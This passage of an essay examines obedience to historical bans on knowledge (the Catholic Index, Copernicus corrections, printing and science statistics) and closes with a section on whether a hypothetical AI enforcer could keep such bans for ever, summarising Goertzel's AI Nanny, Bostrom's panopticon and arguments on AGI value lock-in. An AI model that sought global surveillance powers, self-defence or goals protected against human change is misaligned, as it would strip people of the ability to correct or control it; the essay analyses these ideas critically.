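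Nikolai Krementsov gives more weight to military need. In a passage that Gerovitch quotes, he suggests that if the two sides in the Cold War had competed over biological weapons instead of the atomic bomb, the geneticists would probably have escaped in 1948 and the Academy's physicists might have faced a purge in 1949. He may be too confident about the geneticists, since Lysenko could easily have promised Stalin better biological weapons, as he had promised better wheat. The geneticists' fate would then have depended on how soon Stalin could see that Lysenko's weapons didn't work.

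## How far readers and printers obeyed the Catholic Index

The Index was law for 407 years, from 1559 to 1966. The Catholic Church, like the Soviet state, needed some of the knowledge it condemned, so it often made people cross out part of a book and let them keep the rest. How well people obeyed the Index depended on where they lived and what they wanted to read or print. For example, most Italian owners of Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth made the corrections Rome ordered, but owners in Spain and Portugal did not.

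### The lists and the ten rules

Popes tried to control printing long before they had an Index. In 1515 Leo X repeated an earlier pope's censorship order, probably because people had ignored it, according to Catholic World Report's *When the Church condemned books* (2025).

Local authorities drew up the first lists of prohibited books. The University of Paris published one in 1544, which the University of Notre Dame calls the first formal index. The University of Louvain followed in 1546 on the instructions of the emperor Charles V. The Portuguese Inquisition issued a list in 1547, Venice in 1549 and the Spanish Inquisition in 1551.

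The Roman Inquisition began its own list in 1557 and, after a false start, issued it in 1559 under Pope Paul IV. It condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were banned only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers objected strongly, and in 1564 a papal commission issued a revised Index with ten general rules. According to Bridwell Library's *Ten Rules for the Censorship of Texts*, the rules required a licence from the bishop and the inquisitor to publish a book. They prohibited obscene works but let adults read the ancient classics, and they allowed a generally sound book to circulate once its heresies had been corrected.

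Rome held that the Index bound every Catholic, whether or not his ruler accepted it. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2023) explain in *Freedom of the Press?* that in practice it applied outside Italy only where local authorities adopted it. Portugal, Bavaria and the Catholic Netherlands adopted it, but France and most of Germany did not. Spain took over the Index's ten rules but kept its own list, and no Roman Index was ever binding there.

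### Owners with pens and glue

The Church wanted the works of Luther and Calvin burned, but it let many other banned books survive if someone removed the offending parts. Much of this work fell to the books' owners and sellers.

In a 2017 essay, the historian Hannah Marcus uses damaged copies of books to show how readers and churchmen censored them by inking over passages, pasting paper on them or cutting out whole pages. One example is a copy of *History of Animals* by Conrad Gesner, a Protestant naturalist from Zurich whose books the Index of 1559 had banned. An owner in Pisa changed the letters of Gesner's name into nonsense and struck out the names of Luther and Erasmus, but left the picture of the moose in place. The owner then wrote at the front that the book was now safe to read, citing a mandate from Lelio de' Medici, the city's inquisitor from 1586 to 1603.

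Crossing out the banned passages took the owner a few hours and removed very little of the book's value to a naturalist. It also protected the owner if anyone asked questions. But McMahon observes that crossing out a passage draws attention to it, and an inquisitor would have had to turn every page to check how thoroughly the owner had done it.

The Church also granted exemptions. Comino, Galasso and Graziano note in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (2024) that popes and cardinals could read more than other Italians, and that theologians, jurists and scholars could get permission to use banned books in their studies. Marcus's *Forbidden Knowledge* (2020) describes how physicians argued that banned medical works were useful and obtained licences to read them. Each licence kept a banned book in Italy, where the physician's students or heirs might also read it.

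### Copernicus's book and its corrections

Nicolaus Copernicus published *De revolutionibus*, in which the Earth moves around the Sun, in 1543. The Church took no action against it for 73 years, partly because of an unsigned preface by Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran clergyman who had overseen the last stage of printing. He told readers that the theory did not have to be true, or even probable, as long as it gave the right positions for the planets. Astronomers could therefore use Copernicus's calculations without believing that the Earth moved.

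The Harvard astronomer Gingerich (1981) explains in *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus* that this defence had weakened by 1616. Johannes Kepler had revealed who wrote the preface, so nobody could assume that Copernicus agreed with it. Kepler and Galileo were also arguing that the Earth really moved and that people should not read the Bible literally on such matters. In March 1616 the Congregation of the Index suspended the book "until corrected".

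A report to the Congregation, probably by Cardinal Bonifacio Caetani, gives the reasons for correcting Copernicus's book rather than destroying it. The Church needed astronomy for its calendar, and Copernicus's observations were useful for this. Removing the Earth's motion altogether would have wrecked his system, so the report proposed to turn his assertions about it into hypotheses. Astronomers were used to calculating from false suppositions. They could treat the Earth's motion as another of these, and it would no longer contradict scripture.

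In 1620 the Congregation announced about a dozen corrections to Copernicus's book. Owners had to change the chapter title "On the demonstration of the three-fold motion of the earth" to "On the hypothesis of the three-fold motion of the earth and its demonstration". They also had to delete a sentence praising the vast distance of the stars as God's handiwork, perhaps because it made God seem to approve of the theory. The censors were willing to lose a whole chapter that argued for the Earth's motion, but they preferred to reword it so that students could still follow the order of the book. Gingerich found that the owner of only one copy, in Cremona, had cut the chapter out.

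The outright prohibition lasted only four years. From 1620 Catholics could read the book if they made the required changes. That condition remained law until the Church took the book off the Index in 1835, 219 years after the suspension. Soviet computer specialists later did much the same when they disowned the philosophy of cybernetics and kept the mathematics.

### Gingerich's census

The decree of 1620 specified each change, so Gingerich could tell whether a copy's owner had obeyed it. He examined nearly every surviving copy of the two sixteenth-century editions and traced where most of them had been in 1620. Owners or censors had corrected 33 of the roughly 400 copies now in Europe, or one in twelve, but about 60% of the copies that were in Italy in 1620. Even if all 33 had been in Italy, only about 55 of the surviving copies would have been there, so the figure for Europe is low mainly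 because most copies were elsewhere.

His finished census of 2002 covers 601 copies worldwide. SpaceNews reports the same 60% for Italy and virtually no corrections elsewhere, though it lists ten required changes rather than about a dozen. Bruni presented a follow-up survey of the copies in Rome in *The book nobody should read* (2023), but her summary gives no new count.

The true rate of obedience in Italy could have been higher than 60%, because some frightened owners may have burned their copies, which the census cannot include. Burning a copy was more than the decree required. The rate could also have been lower, because later owners may have been more willing to keep corrected copies, which were legal. The corrections varied in quality. Some owners covered the censored text completely with ink or paper, while Galileo crossed out the lines in his copy so lightly that they were still easy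 to read.

Gingerich found no corrected copies of Copernicus's book in Spain or Portugal, which is surprising because both countries had active inquisitions. He found a likely explanation in a copy in Madrid that had belonged to Juan de Pineda, the theologian who edited the Spanish Index. Pineda had cut out an introduction to the theory by Copernicus's pupil Rheticus, which was included in the 1566 edition and which his Index prohibited. But his Index did not call for any changes to Copernicus's own text, so he made none, although he must have known about the Roman decree.

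In France, Jesuit libraries held many copies of Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* and corrected few of them. Gingerich suggests that the Jesuits saw the Index as the business of the Dominicans, a rival order. A more important reason may be that France had never accepted the Roman Index.

Gingerich considers the effort fruitless and thinks Galileo's trial in 1633 did far more harm to science. He says the suspension probably gave Copernicus publicity, and when the Congregation banned one of Kepler's books in 1619, a correspondent in Venice assured Kepler that Italians would read it all the more closely. The corrections clearly did not stop people from believing that the Earth moved. But owners in Italy obeyed the decree fairly well, considering that no inquisitor could have checked every private library.

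### What happened to banned authors in print

Printers were easier to police than readers. Becker and colleagues tested how much the lists affected them by matching 2,118 listed authors with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each author, city and decade, they recorded whether any printer there had issued the author's work. They then compared the change for listed authors after a list came out with the change for other authors over the same decades, a method called difference-in-differences. In outline, their equation is

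y = β(listed × after) + γX + city + author + decade + error

Here y is 1 if a printer in the city issued the author's work in that decade and 0 otherwise. "Listed" is 1 for authors on the list, "after" is 1 for the decades after its publication, and X is the city's total output of books. The next three terms allow for lasting differences between cities and between authors, and for changes that affected everyone in a given decade. β is then the extra change for listed authors. A general slump in printing would not count as an effect of the list, because it would have affected unlisted authors too.

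Before the Paris list of 1544, an author it named had on average a 6.6% chance of being printed in a given city within 500 kilometres of Paris in a given decade. Over the next thirty years, the list lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or 23%. The number of editions fell by about 32%, though this estimate is less certain. In a footnote to both the 2021 and 2023 versions of their paper, Becker and colleagues also state that the number of books by listed authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to other authors. The smaller figures are safer to use because the 2023 tables show how they were calculated.

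The Paris list condemned particular works, never an author's whole output, but Becker and colleagues counted everything an author wrote because titles were too hard to match. A printer who obeyed the list perfectly could still have issued a listed author's other books, so a fall of 23% does not mean that printers ignored the list 77% of the time.

The lists had much more effect inside the state that issued them. Dividing each estimated fall by the listed authors' earlier chance of appearing in print gives these rough percentages:

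| List | Fall inside the issuing state | Fall in other places within 500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 32% | 20% |
| Louvain, 1546 | 69% | 15% |
| Venice, 1549 | 94% | 20% |
| Rome, 1559 | 40% | 31% (may be chance) |
| Parma, 1580 | 88% | 18% |

Some of the larger figures start from a very small base. In the state of Parma, for example, listed authors had less than a 1% chance of appearing in print even before the list. The Spanish and Portuguese lists seem to have changed little for the same reason. The Spanish Inquisition had been prosecuting authors and printers for decades before it issued a list, so printers there hardly ever printed the authors who later appeared on it. The list's small effect in Spain is therefore a sign of strong enforcement, although Spain also had a young printing industry and expensive paper.

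Printers also complied more in cities surrounded by many places named after saints, which Becker and colleagues use as a sign of local piety. After the Paris list, the likelihood of printing a listed author fell by about a third in these cities and by about an eighth elsewhere, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Some printers may have obeyed because they agreed with the Church. But place names are an indirect measure of belief, and devout customers could have had the same effect by refusing to buy listed authors' books.

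The 2023 paper also examines whether cities gained from defying the lists. Using the birthplaces and places of death of about 32,000 notable people, it finds that a city that printed 1% more forbidden books attracted about 0.04% more notable newcomers in the following decade. At that rate, a city that doubled its output of forbidden books would have attracted about 3% more newcomers of this kind. The link was strongest for scholars and for books in everyday languages rather than Latin. The books may not have caused even this small effect, because a tolerant city could attract both bold printers and famous people. The earlier version (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert 2021) also reported that cities that printed more forbidden books grew faster, but the 2023 version leaves out the analysis behind this claim.

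### Venetian printers after 1559

Venice produced about three-quarters of the books printed in Italy in the sixteenth century, and its government long ignored papal complaints about them. It could do so while it had good relations with England and the Protestant princes of Germany. In 1547 Henry VIII died and Charles V defeated the princes. Venice, which also faced a growing threat from the Ottomans, now needed the pope and the emperor as allies, so it set up a court for heresy with three lay members and three clerics.

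Enforcement in Venice took years to develop. The government never enforced the 1549 list of banned books because publishers fought it so hard, and it withdrew another list in 1554. It did enforce the Roman Index of 1559. From 1569 inquisitors could inspect printers' shops and storehouses, and over the next two years they confiscated thousands of books. They also checked imports at the customs house and required anyone caught with a banned book to say who had sold it. One printer had to live on bread and water every Friday for a year. Fines were usually light, but losing stock could ruin a business. When the authorities burned the Talmud in 1553, a single printer lost about 24,000 ducats' worth of books, while the legal fine for publishing a forbidden book was only 50 to 100 ducats.

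Comino and colleagues followed 27 family firms that printed in Venice both before 1540 and after 1575. Between 1520 and 1547, eighteen of them had published at least one book that later appeared on an index, and nine had not. The two groups' output followed similar trends until 1559. After that, the eighteen each published about 6.6 fewer new editions a year than the other nine's trend would predict, a relative fall of about 49%. A comparison with German and Swiss publishers suggests that half of this gap came from the eighteen printing less and half from their rivals printing more. The Index therefore shifted business between Venetian printers about as much as it reduced it.

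The exposed firms lost far more than the banned titles, which had made up only about 3.5% of their output. Their production of unlisted books fell by nearly as much as their total production, and the biggest drop was in poetry, prose and drama in Italian. Comino and colleagues offer several reasons. The rules were vague, so a printer could not predict which new play a censor would find obscene. Authors and customers may have avoided a firm whose name had appeared on an index. Printers also had skills and contacts suited to particular kinds of book, so they could not easily switch to safer ones. The data cannot show which reason mattered most.

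The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only nine firms for comparison. The standard error is consistent with a loss of about 1 to 12 editions a year. Some of the unexposed firms may also have grown because the Church was creating demand for approved books. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* gives the example of Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, who published more than forty editions of an officially approved prayer book.

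These findings seem to conflict with Becker and colleagues, who find that the Venetian list of 1549 had a strong effect although the government never enforced it. The thirty years they studied after 1549 include the Roman lists of 1559 and 1564, which probably account for much of that effect. But they also find a smaller fall in the first ten years, mostly before the Roman lists. Printers may have replaced a few risky authors with others as soon as they saw the government's attitude change, which would leave a firm's total output unchanged until 1559.

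Enforcement in Venice weakened after the city's printers won concessions in a dispute over the Roman Index of 1596. Banned books began to circulate again during the seventeenth century, and Venetian firms eventually printed them. The Index was thus effective in Venice for roughly half a century, though it remained Church law for more than 350 years after that.

### Why obedience varied so much

Obedience to the Index varied mostly with the local ruler's attitude, because outside the Papal States the papacy depended on other governments to enforce it. Venice searched shops and seized books while it wanted papal support and lost interest afterwards. For some decades most of Italy's many rulers followed the Church on this matter and acted almost as one. Elsewhere a forbidden author could find printers nearby. The Paris lists drove business to Lyon and other provincial towns where the theologians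 could not enforce them, and Dutch printers supplied some of what Paris no longer printed. According to The New York Review of Books, librarians in Oxford even used the Index as a guide to the best Protestant scholarship.

Obedience also depended on the work and risk involved. A printer had a known address, heavy equipment and hundreds of copies in a storeroom, and he could make a living from other books. An owner with one volume at home could correct it with a pen with almost no effort, or ignore the order with little chance that anyone would notice.

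Some kinds of book also had stronger defenders than others. Few Italian officials defended Protestant religious works, and the historian Paul Grendler, quoted by Comino and colleagues, thinks the Inquisition kept them from "all but a few Italians". The Talmud had even less protection, and Hebrew printing stopped in Venice for at least ten years. But physicians and astronomers could argue that the Church needed their books, and they got licences and corrected copies.

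Literature was harder to control because educated clergy enjoyed it too. Catholic Herald's *The Index of Prohibited Books* describes how the Church failed to suppress the *Decameron*, Boccaccio's popular collection of often bawdy tales, and approved an amended version that blamed a sin on students instead of monks. Censors also produced a cleaned-up version of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, but readers kept looking for the original.

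## Whether the Index reduced science in Italy

Gingerich thinks that the Church achieved little by censoring Copernicus and did far more harm to science by trying Galileo in 1633. But the economists Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, estimate that censorship reduced Italian scholars' output far more than a long fall in incomes did. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a ban can change what people choose to write even if readers evade it. Gingerich studied what owners did to their copies of one book by Copernicus, while the economists studied what nearly 3,000 scholars published over 350 years.

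### Galileo's trial as a warning

The Roman Inquisition tried Galileo for arguing that the Earth moves around the Sun. It made him renounce the idea and put him under house arrest for the rest of his life, and the Church put his work on the Index. He was the most famous scientist in Italy, so less prominent scientists could hardly expect better treatment. Dewitte, Drago and colleagues (2023) say in *Science under Inquisition* that the Inquisition usually publicized the outcome of such trials, partly to discourage other scholars.

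Galileo's trial was a warning even to people outside the Inquisition's reach. René Descartes was living in the Dutch Republic when he heard about it, and he wrote that he had almost decided to burn all his papers, or at least to let nobody see them. *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth* (Cabello, 2024) treats this as self-censorship.

Most people who gave up a subject left no such letter. Michelangelo Ricci, born in 1619, was a capable mathematician in Rome who abandoned mathematics and became an authority on Church law. Blasutto and de la Croix mention him as an example of talent moving to a safe subject. But his reasons are unknown, and Church law also offered a better career, since Ricci ended his life as a cardinal. The trial also did not end Italian physics. About ten years after it, Evangelista Torricelli, Galileo's successor as mathematician to the grand duke of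 Tuscany, invented the mercury barometer.

An entry on the Index was much less frightening than a trial. The Church listed a novel by the poet John Barclay in 1608 because it mocked Jesuit schools. Eight years later the pope invited him to Rome, where he lived until his death and went on publishing. Even Jacques-Hyacinthe Serry, a theologian who advised the Congregation of the Index, had several works on the list.

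### The fall in scholars' publications

Blasutto and de la Croix collected the names of people who taught at Italian universities or belonged to academies (learned societies) between 1400 and 1750. They counted each person's publications in WorldCat, a catalogue that combines the holdings of thousands of libraries. The count includes every edition of a work, even those printed after the author's death. They then checked which scholars had at least one work on the Index.

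| Years | Published scholars in Italy | Median publications, Italy | Median publications, rest of Europe | Italian scholars with a censored work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–69 | 210 | 72 | 11 | 7% |
| 1470–1539 | 401 | 93 | 44 | 11% |
| 1540–1609 | 773 | 73 | 61 | 8% |
| 1610–79 | 778 | 40 | 68 | 7% |
| 1680–1749 | 782 | 27 | 60 | 5% |

Italy still had plenty of scholars, but the typical one published much less. In 1470–1539 the median censored scholar had about 1,180 publications, nearly thirteen times the median for all Italian scholars. By 1680–1749 the figure was about 170, or six times the overall median. Blasutto and de la Croix think the most gifted people had switched to work the Church would accept, though they acknowledge that the Church may also have changed its policy.

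### How removing a few books could have a large effect

Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to separate the effect of censorship from other causes. In the model, each generation learns from a sample of the books the last one left. An author takes the best idea he finds in books that conform to Church teaching and the best in books that do not, tries to improve on each, and ends up with two possible books. Printers compare the two and decide which kind to issue. Censors remove a fixed share of the non-conforming books, so young authors have fewer good ones to build on. Their own non-conforming books are then weaker, and printers issue fewer of them.

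If r is the number of non-conforming authors for every conforming one, the model's equation reduces to

r in the next generation = (1 − β) × r²

where β is the share of non-conforming books that censors remove. The ratio is squared because the larger group passes on better ideas as well as more books. Without censorship, non-conforming authors become more common once they are more than half of all authors. With β at 18%, the rate that best fits the Italian data, they need to be more than 55%. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that they were 52% in 1470–1539, so censorship was enough to turn slow growth into decline.

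The table shows how the share changes under the formula, starting from 51.5%, which rounds to the paper's 52%. The final figures match those from the paper's simulations.

| Years | Non-conforming share with 18% censorship | Without censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% |
| 1540–1609 | 48% | 53% |
| 1610–79 | 41% | 56% |
| 1680–1749 | 29% | 62% |

This result depends heavily on the starting point. If 49% of authors had been non-conforming at the start, that share would have fallen to 42% by the last period even without censors. Nobody has counted these authors. Blasutto and de la Croix infer their number mainly from the share of scholars whom the Church censored, which fell from 11% to 5%. But the Church would also have censored fewer people if it had become more lenient. In an online appendix, Blasutto and de la Croix let the rate of censorship vary over time and find that it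 stayed between 17% and 20%. This makes growing leniency a somewhat less likely explanation, but they still need the model to distinguish authors who obeyed from those whom the censors missed.

### What "43% higher" means

The paper's main result is that the average log publications of Italian scholars in 1680–1749 would have been 43% higher without censorship. In the model, the average was 4.2 with censorship and 6.0 without it. Equal steps in a logarithm are equal multiples of the original number, so a small difference in logarithms can be a large difference in publications. Converted back, the averages are about 67 and 400 publications, so the typical scholar would have had about six times as many without censorship, not just 43% more.

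The model's average for the last period is higher than the real average of 3.4. Blasutto and de la Croix apply their 43% to the real figure and get 4.9, slightly above the British average of 4.7. That would mean an increase from about 30 publications to 130, a little more than fourfold.

The percentage also depends on the unit of counting. If the economists had counted publications in tens, the same sixfold gap would have appeared as a rise of about 95%. The claimed effect is therefore much larger than "43%" suggests, which is a reason to be more cautious about it.

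The comparison with the economy uses the same scale. Italian income per person fell by about 20% after the first period, and in the model poorer people buy fewer books and so learn less. If incomes had not fallen, average log publications would have been 12% higher, or roughly two-thirds more publications.

About half the effect of censorship came from authors and printers moving to conforming work, and the other half from the loss of the censored books. The two parts overlap, since changing only the quality of each kind of book accounts for 68% of the loss and changing only the mix of the two kinds accounts for 83%. Blasutto and de la Croix divide the overlap between them in proportion.

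In the main model, authors move to safer work only because they have fewer good non-conforming books to learn from, not because they fear punishment. In their appendix, Blasutto and de la Croix add a version in which authors and printers also fear punishment and so value a non-conforming book about 2.4% less. In that version, average log publications would have been 45% higher without direct censorship, and 68% higher without either censorship or fear. Even a little fear has a large effect in this model, because each generation's choices limit what the next can learn.

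### Problems with the estimate

A count of editions in modern libraries is a rough measure of scholarly quality. A popular preacher can rank above a mathematician who published one short but important proof, and older authors have had longer to be reprinted. When Blasutto and de la Croix use the length of authors' Wikipedia pages instead, the estimated gain rises to 59%, the highest result in their checks. The lowest is 27%. The checks vary the measure and the sample, but most keep the same basic model.

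Their figures by subject are harder to reconcile with a decline in science.

| Median publications in Italy | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences | 66 | 161 | 76 | 62 |
| Medicine | 60 | 76 | 63 | 29 |
| Humanities | 140 | 100 | 49 | 38 |
| Theology | 96 | 75 | 58 | 17 |
| Law | 84 | 22 | 6 | 14 |

Italian scientists published almost as much in 1680–1749 as in 1470–1539, and their share of Italian scholars rose from 9% to 20%. Output fell most sharply in law and theology, the fields one would expect cautious people to choose. The model could still be right, because an astronomer who avoided writing about the Earth's motion would count as conforming. Italian scientists did lose their lead over the rest of Europe. Their median output was 161 in 1540–1609, compared with 96 elsewhere in Europe, but by 1680–1749 it was 62, compared with 79. Even so, most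 of the general decline was in fields other than science.

The Italian median also recovered among the best-known scholars, those with long Wikipedia pages. It fell from 828 in 1470–1539 to 435 in 1610–79, then rose to 668, almost exactly the figure for Europe as a whole. Some of these people were foreign members of Italian academies, so the figures may overstate the recovery among scholars who lived in Italy.

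A more basic difficulty is that the model allows for few causes of decline. Historians have blamed Italy's troubles on war, plague, powerful guilds and the shift of trade to the Atlantic. The model includes these only if they reduced incomes or, in separate tests, shortened scholars' lives or reduced city populations. Those tests find small effects, since city populations had recovered by 1750. But scholars' output could also have fallen because princes stopped paying astronomers or universities began to appoint professors for their family connections, and the model would probably attribute much of that loss to censorship.

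Blasutto and de la Croix also treat a censored scholar's work as unavailable, although the Church often banned one title or asked only for corrections, as it did with Copernicus. They try a version with imperfect enforcement, based on the fall in printing that Becker and colleagues found after the Roman Index, and the 43% figure hardly changes. But that fall reflects only how often printers stopped issuing an author, and people could still read the old copies.

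The journal that published the paper checked that its data and code reproduce the results, which helps to rule out mistakes in the calculations but not mistaken assumptions. Researchers who used other data provide better tests.

### Evidence from careers

Dewitte and colleagues studied the careers of 11,550 notable people born between 1454 and 1618. Among those born before 1522, 17.8% became scientists in the states that the Roman Inquisition would later control, against 13.7% elsewhere. Among those born later, who had not reached twenty when the Inquisition began in 1542, the shares were 10.7% and 11.2% respectively. The share of scientists therefore fell in both groups of states, but much further where the Inquisition operated.

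Scientists who fled Italy raised the count elsewhere, so a simple comparison of Italy with other places would be misleading. Dewitte and colleagues therefore model both which career a young person chooses and where he later lives. They estimate that 10.6% of notable Italians became scientists under the Inquisition and that 13.9% would have without it, a reduction of about 24%.

Dewitte and colleagues can also separate three possible causes. The Inquisition's presence made scientists 11 percentage points less likely to live in a place. With fewer scientists there, fewer people could train the next generation. But the researchers find no clear effect from the Inquisition's attempt to make science disreputable, at least within about the first seventy-five years.

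This is stronger evidence of deterrence than the study of publications, but the data omit anyone who gave up science and never became famous. The model also assumes that wages would have been the same without the Inquisition. Since the Inquisition also enforced the Index, the results cannot separate the effect of fear of arrest from the effect of banning books.

Galileo's trial in 1633 probably does not explain most of the loss. The youngest people in the sample were about fifteen at the time, and most of the sample had chosen their careers well before then. The trial may have made matters worse, but Italians had already been turning away from science for decades.

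### Evidence from cities

Cabello counted the famous scientists born per inhabitant in each of about 650 European cities, and compared the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries with the seventeenth. In cities under Catholic rule, the seventeenth-century rate was about 45% lower than it would have been if it had followed the trend in other cities.

Wikidata, the source of Cabello's biographies, may list Protestants more fully than Catholics, which would bias that comparison. Comparing Italian cities with one another largely avoids this problem. Cities with an Inquisition tribunal fell about 30% behind the others, and those under Spanish rule, where the authorities were especially strict, fell about 46% behind. Cabello controls for population growth, universities and early printing, among other things, but Spanish-ruled cities may still have differed in ways he could not measure.

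The Low Countries are a natural comparison. The revolt against Spain began there in 1566 and spread across the whole region, but Spanish troops, who came from the south, recovered only the southern part. Antwerp, once the region's most common birthplace of scientists, became a minor one. Many scientists left Catholic territory, though Cabello finds that their emigration had little effect on later science.

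His data also partly support Gingerich. In Italy, Spain, Portugal and Belgium taken together, the more famous researchers declined faster than the less famous ones, especially after the early 1630s. But a severe Spanish index appeared at almost the same time as Galileo's trial, so the figures cannot show which mattered more.

Many historians reject the idea that the Catholic reaction to Protestantism harmed science. They point out that Jesuits taught and practised science, that trials like Galileo's were rare, and that Protestant propaganda exaggerated the Inquisition's cruelty. These are good objections to the claim that the Church was hostile to science, but weaker ones to Cabello's claim, because measures aimed at heresy could have harmed science unintentionally. Cities that Calvinists controlled almost completely also lost scientists, which suggests that effective control mattered more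 than Catholic doctrine.

Cities in areas divided among many rulers seem to have lost less of their creative activity during religious conflicts, because persecution there was ineffective, according to Cabello's conference slides, *Divided into progress!* This supports the single-ruler view. Italy also had many rulers, but as long as most of them cooperated with Rome, a scholar who wanted to escape usually had to leave the peninsula.

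### Why deterrence can outweigh confiscation

The surgeon Niccolò Buccella dissected corpses with students in Padua. According to Dewitte and colleagues, he left in 1571 after the Inquisition threatened to arrest him, and he eventually became surgeon to the king of Poland. Padua lost his work and whatever his future students would have done.

Confiscation rarely causes losses of that kind. If inspectors destroy 200 of the 400 copies of an astronomy book, the other 200 contain the same knowledge, and a printer abroad can make more. But suppose each astronomer trains one student on average, and in every generation one student in ten chooses a safer subject. After five generations, only 59 astronomers would remain for every 100 at the start, even if every book survived.

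Forbidden books often reached readers despite the Index, but the studies of careers and cities both suggest that science declined most where scholars had most reason to be afraid. Nobody has measured the effects of fear and confiscation separately in Italy, but fear probably did more damage to science. Even if he could hide his forbidden books, a young astronomer had to consider whether he could work publicly under his own name for forty years.

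That kind of deterrence works only while people believe the threat. Cabello finds that the number of scientists recovered when inquisitors became less active or rulers began to tolerate Protestants.

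## Whether a far more capable enforcer could keep such bans

Unlike the inquisitors, a hypothetical AI system powerful enough to police what people study and build might never relax its enforcement. It would not die of old age, and it could perhaps watch every laboratory at once. Nobody has built such a system, so the case that it could keep a ban permanently depends on arguments about what advanced AI could do.

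### Two schemes for watching everyone

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) made the most direct proposal for an AI enforcer, which he wanted to be temporary. It would be "as far above humans as humans are above apes" in intelligence, have access to surveillance all over the world, and control a huge number of robots. Its programmers would give it fixed goals, including ending disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would avoid changing those goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. Within 200 years, it would hand over the world to a more intelligent AI.

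Goertzel thinks that nobody can halt technology by ordinary means, that small groups can do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that regulators are too slow to stop them. The Nanny would give people time to work out how to build much more intelligent machines safely. He opposes a permanent or very long restriction on new technology, and he calls the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary. But a similar machine might keep a ban for good if its programmers left out the handover. The abstract of his later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for either delaying the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, or preventing it for ever.

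In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Punishing offenders afterwards would have been little use, and one country that failed to police its people would have endangered all the others. So he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings live and sends suspicious ones to human officers. He presents this as a thought experiment about what safety might require, and he recognises that a tyrant could use the same system.

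Mann's Red Queen could behead only people who were at hand. Under either of these schemes, everyone would always be at hand.

According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that programmers building a safe version of Goertzel's Nanny would have to solve most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", an AI that reliably acts in people's interests. Goertzel thinks the Nanny would be easier to build, because a Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while redesigning itself into something vastly more intelligent. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection matters less for a ban, because an enforcer could keep people out of a science without being safe or kind. It would only need to keep that one aim and apply it correctly, though even this may be very hard.

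### Rulers who need no successor

Soviet genetics recovered after the party removed Khrushchev in 1964, and in *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) thinks whole regimes are vulnerable to a change of leader. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China moved towards a market economy under Deng Xiaoping after Mao died. Hitler's government lasted less than thirteen years, but it fell in a war. Caplan asks whether such regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck, and concludes that "succession is the key to longevity", but that a totalitarian state also has to keep up with freer countries. To do this, it must let its future leaders see something of the outside world, which weakens their faith in the system.

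Caplan (2010) later gave Mikhail Gorbachev as an example of a leader who lacked the founders' ruthlessness. He claimed that Stalin, in Gorbachev's position, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. Nobody can test this claim, and even a ruthless leader would have faced the Soviet Union's economic troubles. One participant in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that successors tend to be milder because a dictator gets rid of everyone almost as ruthless as he is. North Korea may be different because its rulers have chosen successors from their own family, though another participant questions whether this selects for effective brutality.

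Bans on science and technology have survived more successions than Caplan's argument suggests. Dozens of popes kept the Index, and four shoguns in a row kept the ban on Jesuit science books before Yoshimune lifted it. Even Khrushchev kept Stalin's ban on genetics. New rulers seem to leave most of the old rules alone, so a ban often continues after a succession that could have ended it.

An AI enforcer might never have a successor. According to *What is lock-in*, the physicist Jess Riedel defines lock-in by describing a world in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions. If that agency is an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) whose values never change, those values are locked in.

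Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that this will become technically possible. People age and die, and their successors have different values, but a computer can keep an exact copy of a goal. An institution run by AGI could store its goals in many places, compare the copies and correct any that had changed. For hard decisions it could consult a fresh copy of the original system, as if the Soviet party could have kept consulting the Stalin of 1948 about biology. They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

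Keeping several copies can make the enforcer's goals much less likely to change. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in any year, and that at the end of the year the system restores every copy to the version that most of them share. With three copies, the goals change only if at least two are corrupted in the same year, which has a chance of about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance is about 0.001%. These figures assume that the copies are corrupted independently. If the designers make the same mistake in all five, or an attacker finds a way into all five, the majority will be wrong too.

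Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he names this kind of lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### No outside source

Japan's isolation ended when American warships arrived in 1853, and every famous ban left some outside source of what it prohibited. An AI that ruled the whole world would face no foreign countries. For the same reason, Caplan considers world government the great political danger. On Econlib in 2008, he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 years. He admits that this estimate involves a good deal of guesswork, and his argument is about human rulers. He also warns that exaggerated fears of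 disaster could become the excuse for such a government.

Goertzel accepts that his Nanny would need something close to a world government. Either the most powerful countries would have to cooperate much more than they do now, or one party would have to install the Nanny without asking everyone else. In the second case, the Nanny would impose its bans on nearly everybody.

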